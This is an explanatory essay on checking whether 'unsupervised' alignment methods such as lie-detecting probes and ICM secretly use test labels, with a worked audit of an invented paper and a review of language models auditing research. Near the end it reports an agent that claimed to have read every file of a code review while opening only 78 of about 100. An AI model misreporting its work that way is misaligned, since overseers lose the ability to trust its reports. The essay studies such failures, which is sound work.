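| 7. Entirely new dataset | Shortcuts, duplicates and groupings peculiar to the first dataset | Faults that both datasets share; models that recognise tests | Weeks |

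### Listing every use of labels

The team lists its decisions and records, for each one, the options it considered, how it chose, which labels influenced the choice, and whether a user would have those labels. The list should include the choice of sign, layer, prompt, seed, threshold and stopping point, as well as excluded examples and ideas dropped after a poor score. By Gelman and Loken's argument, a team that tried only one prompt should also say what it would have done if the score had been low. Settings copied from earlier work should also be listed, because someone may have tuned them on the same benchmark, which Leech and colleagues call "meta-contamination".

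The list also allows a rough limit on how much luck contributed. If a team uses *n* test labels to choose among *K* versions, the measured accuracy of the chosen version exceeds its true accuracy, on average, by at most

√(ln *K* / (2*n*)).

For a probe with 32 possible layers and two signs, *K* is 64. With 400 test items, the limit is about seven percentage points. This worst case holds however strongly the versions' errors are correlated, but it assumes that the versions existed before the team saw any scores. If the team created more in response to scores, *K* has to include every version it might have tried, which nobody can count reliably. The formula covers only luck and leaves out the real advantage of a better layer that a user without labels could not have found.

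### Giving baselines the same choices

If a team used test labels to choose the sign and layer of its probe, it should do the same for, say, 1,000 random directions, then report the full distribution of their scores and where its own probe falls in it. Roger's replication of CCS showed that such directions can score far above 50%. The check takes minutes once the activations are saved. For a prompting method, the equivalent baseline is a prompt whose examples have random labels.

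The untrained model's accuracy should be measured just as carefully. On the Gender dataset, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without any examples, whereas the original ICM study reported about 65%. With many correctly labelled examples, they measured about 78%, compared with about 80% in the original study. This left a gap of about three points for an unsupervised method to close, instead of 15. They don't know why their results differed from the original study's, but they suspect differences in prompt format.

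A high random baseline does not prove leakage, but it makes a high score weak evidence that the method works. Leakage is still possible when the baseline is low. If the training data reveal which answers share a label, a trained method can use this information, but the baseline will not show it because a random direction is not learned from the data.

### Selecting with permitted signals only

The team next repeats the selection without using the withheld labels. For example, it might choose the last checkpoint, the seed with the lowest training loss, and a layer at a fixed depth. The difference between the two scores estimates how much selecting with the labels raised the original score. Averaging over seeds makes this estimate less noisy.

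This check is less reliable if a team can pick whichever permitted rule happens to score well, and there are usually several to choose from. The team can prevent this by writing down the rule before the rerun or by reporting results for all the rules. The rerun is most informative for unstable methods, such as ICM in the runs that collapsed, because their scores depend heavily on when they stop.

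### Changing the labels

The fourth check applies the label-changing condition to the code. A reviewer replaces the withheld labels in the least processed file available with random ones, reruns the whole pipeline from the first script, and compares the new predictions with the original ones item by item. The reviewer leaves unchanged any labels that the claim allows the method to use.

The reviewer should first run the unchanged code twice, because, as Leech and colleagues explain, graphics processors can give slightly different results even with fixed seeds. Drawing new random labels is a stronger test than shuffling the existing ones, because shuffling preserves the share of true statements and would miss a threshold set from that share. One draw may not be enough. If the only leak is the choice of a probe's sign, random labels will lead to the same sign half the time, so one run has a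 50% chance of revealing the leak and five runs have a 97% chance.

The rerun cannot detect choices that people have already made. If a researcher compared 32 layers and then typed "layer 14" into a settings file, changing the labels does not change that number. The written statement has to cover such choices.

### Why deleting the label column is weaker

Many teams would instead delete the labels and confirm that the method still runs. This fails if an earlier step used the labels to compute something that stays in the file. Suppose a dataset has four answers to the question of which river flows through Vienna, and a preparation script gives answers with the same label the same group identifier:

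| Answer | Label | Group | Changed label | Rebuilt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube | True | A | True | A |
| The Rhine | False | B | False | B |
| The Elbe | False | B | True | A |
| The Seine | False | B | False | B |

The method finds the answer with the highest confidence, the Danube, and marks everything in that group as true and the rest as false. All four predictions are correct. If the team deletes the label column from the prepared file, the predictions stay correct because the groups remain, and the team wrongly concludes that the method needs no labels.

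Changing labels in the prepared file also fails to reveal the leak, because the groups stay the same. If the reviewer instead changes the Elbe's label in the raw file and rebuilds the groups, the Elbe joins the Danube's group and the method marks it as true. Since this prediction changed, the labels must have influenced the method. The TruthfulQA groups in the ICM experiments depended on the labels in the same way.

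Deleting the labels from the raw file would usually make the preparation script crash. The crash is a useful warning, but a script that reads labels only to compute the final score would crash too. Some scripts might instead group all the answers with missing labels together and keep running.

For automated research, the procedure includes the agents' whole search. A full test of the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues would therefore require changing the labels on the scoring server and repeating the search. Using a sealed test set takes fewer resources in such cases.

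### A detector from outside the project

A team that used a detector or judge during development needs a different one for the final score, preferably one from another developer that works in a different way. The second one may still share the first one's biases, so human ratings of a random sample are the best reference. The sample must include outputs that the original detector did not flag. If raters read 300 unflagged outputs and find none bad, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs are bad. Raters can share blind spots too, especially on tasks that people cannot judge well.

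### A sealed test set

Someone outside the team holds the labels and computes one score from the team's final predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a similar arrangement for science in general, in which an impartial third party keeps a secret test set. Some scientists go further and hide the results from themselves. *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* describes blind analysis, in which a computer shifts the data by an amount that nobody knows until everyone has agreed on the analysis.

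The sealed test set has to be large enough for one score to be informative. With 400 items and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5 points either way. The team also needs a rule for bugs it finds after seeing the score. It can fix the bug and report both scores, but the second is no longer from a sealed test. If the new items come from the same source as the old ones, they will contain the same shortcuts.

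### A new dataset

For the last check, the team freezes the method and tests it on data that other people collected in a different way, ideally data newer than the model's training data. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on papers posted on single days after the knowledge cut-off of every model tested.

The team must not retune the method with the new labels, or the new dataset becomes another validation set. A lower score on the new dataset may mean that the first result depended on a leak, or just that the new task is harder or different. Running the baseline and the ceiling on both datasets helps to distinguish these explanations.

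A method that passes all seven checks may still succeed because the pretraining data contains human answers, or because the model recognises tests. Testing for either possibility requires the separate experiments described in the previous section.

### A worked audit

An invented paper makes this headline claim: "Without any labels, our probe detects a language model's lies with 84% accuracy, compared with 62% for asking the model whether it lied." The team collected responses from one model, and two raters labelled each response as honest or a lie. The team trained the probe on 1,600 responses without using their labels and tested it on 400 others.

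A reviewer asks for a statement of label uses and receives this:

| Decision | Options | How the team chose | Labels used | Available to a user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to include | All those collected | Kept those on which the raters agreed, then equal numbers of lies and honest responses | All | No |
| Prompt | 5 | Best test accuracy | Test | No |
| Layer | 32 | Best test accuracy | Test | No |
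| Random seed | 10 | Lowest training loss | None | Yes |
| Stopping point | 1 | Copied from an earlier paper | None, if that paper used other data | Yes, if so |
| Sign | 2 | Best test accuracy | Test | No |
| Threshold | Up to 401 | Best test accuracy | Test | No |

The last row has at most 401 options because there are only 401 places to divide 400 test scores. Multiplying the numbers of options for the choices that the team made using test labels gives *K* = 5 · 32 · 2 · 401, or 128,320. By the formula above, luck could explain up to 12 of the 84 points. The earlier paper used different data, so the stopping point is acceptable.

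The reviewer then asks for the reruns. The team first selects settings for the baselines the same way it did for the probe. Asking the model with the best of the five prompts scores 66%, and random directions average 71% with the best prompt, layer, sign and threshold.

For the rerun with permitted selection, the team chooses the middle layer in advance and uses the prompt with the lowest training loss. It sets the probe's sign and threshold with 20 scripted responses, ten of them simple facts and ten obvious falsehoods. These are labels too, but any user could write them. The probe's accuracy falls to 76%.

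Next, the reviewer replaces the raters' verdicts in the raw file with random ones. The predictions change because the preparation script used those verdicts to select the probe's training responses. When the team trains the probe on all the collected responses, including disputed ones, the predictions no longer depend on the verdicts, and accuracy on the original test set is 71%. The check for a reused detector does not apply because people supplied the labels and training used no detector.

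Finally, the team scores the frozen probe once on 400 sealed responses from the same source and once on 400 responses that another group collected from a different model.

| Version | Probe | Asking the model | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 84% | 62% | Not reported |
| Same choices for every method | 84% | 66% | 71% |
| Permitted choices only | 76% | 62% | 56% |
| Also trained on all responses | 71% | 62% | 55% |
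| Sealed test set | 70% | 61% | 54% |
| New dataset | 63% | 60% | 53% |

Since the corrected method uses 20 labels, the team also trains an ordinary probe on just the 20 labelled responses. The probe scores 62% on the sealed set, so the unlabelled data did help.

The team can now restate its claim: "Using 20 scripted examples and no other labels, our probe detects clear-cut lies by one model with 70% accuracy (95% interval 65 to 75%), compared with 61% for asking the model. On a second model, its three-point lead could be due to chance." The team needs to specify "clear-cut" because the test sets include only responses on which the raters agreed. The method still works on the first model, but its lead over asking has fallen from 22 points to nine.

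### Do the checks slow exploratory work?

The checks allow a team to use labels freely while exploring a new idea, provided it then describes the method as tuned with labels or reruns the final version without them. Researchers need quick feedback at that stage, and a rule against looking at labels would make many projects impractical. Leech and colleagues similarly think that preregistration, which means publishing an analysis plan in advance, suits evaluation better than the "chaotic" process of designing a model.

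Keeping a log takes a few minutes per decision, but reconstructing one months later may be impossible. A small team may not have the resources for a sealed test set or a second dataset, but it can still carry out the first three checks and limit its claim accordingly. An early paper that reports "84% with the layer and sign chosen on test labels" helps other researchers decide whether to put more resources into testing the idea.

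### Is some label use harmless?

Some leakage is harmless. Choosing the sign of a probe that works well needs only a handful of labels, and in Sharma's experiments, rescaling variables with all the data had almost no effect on average. A reviewer who treated every entry in the statement as a fatal flaw would reject sound work. But a team cannot assume that its own leak is harmless. It can measure the effect with the rerun that uses permitted selection, and if the score barely moves, it can report that and keep its headline result.

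The size of a leak can matter as much as its presence. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports data leakage in 57% of the papers it considers on language models in security research. It also describes an experiment in which between 20% and 100% of the test set was added to the training data of models that detect vulnerable code. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose almost linearly with the share added, so a few leaked items would probably have inflated it only slightly.

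### Audits by language models

Reviewers rarely have time for such checks. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting flawed papers. Several groups have therefore tested whether language models can audit papers.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. The system flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. People checked 316 of these and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To test how many mistakes the system misses, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. The study did not audit for leakage, because the researchers instructed the system not to comment on experimental design.

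Zubeldia and colleagues planted 180 errors in 15 recent machine learning papers and compared 11 AI reviewers on them. They also ran the reviewers on clean copies and counted the share of flags that were clearly false:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | False flags on clean copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% | 13% |
| Skepthical, their own system of several models and tools | 76.7% | 4% |
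| GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt | 63.9% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt | 11.1% | 3.5% |

The difference in errors found between the first two could be due to chance. The instructions had a large effect on some models, raising Gemini's detection rate from 11.1% to 51.1%. The planted errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and internal consistency. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice missing controls or inadequate experiments, which is where most leakage would show. Language models judged many of the results, and a person checked their judgements of detected errors for only one paper.

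One study, *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026), did ask about leakage. Varga gave six language models a paper that reported about 99% accuracy at recognising gestures. The data came from six people, and the researchers had apparently split the data at random, so the same people were in both the training and the test set. All six models identified the problem. But the prompt asked specifically whether the results were free from leakage, and the study included no clean paper for comparison, so a model that always answers "leakage" would have done equally well. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns against relying on detection rates reported without the false-alarm rate and how the task was framed.

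An auditor that sees only the paper cannot detect choices the paper omits. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, gives its auditing model the code and logs of every attempted experiment in the prompt. The auditor checks whether the research system reported only the run with the best test score, and must cite direct evidence for any finding of leakage.

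More material creates another problem, because the auditor may not read it all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent running Claude Fable 5 that was reviewing about 100 files of infrastructure code. The agent said it had read every file, but it had opened only 78 and read 48% of the lines. The only planted defect was in a file it had not opened. Anyone using such an auditor should compare its report with the record of the files it opened.

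None of these experiments measures how often a language model finds leakage in alignment papers. Researchers could measure this by planting known leaks in the code of sound projects and giving auditors both the altered and the clean versions. For example, the altered code could use test labels to choose a layer or to compute groups.
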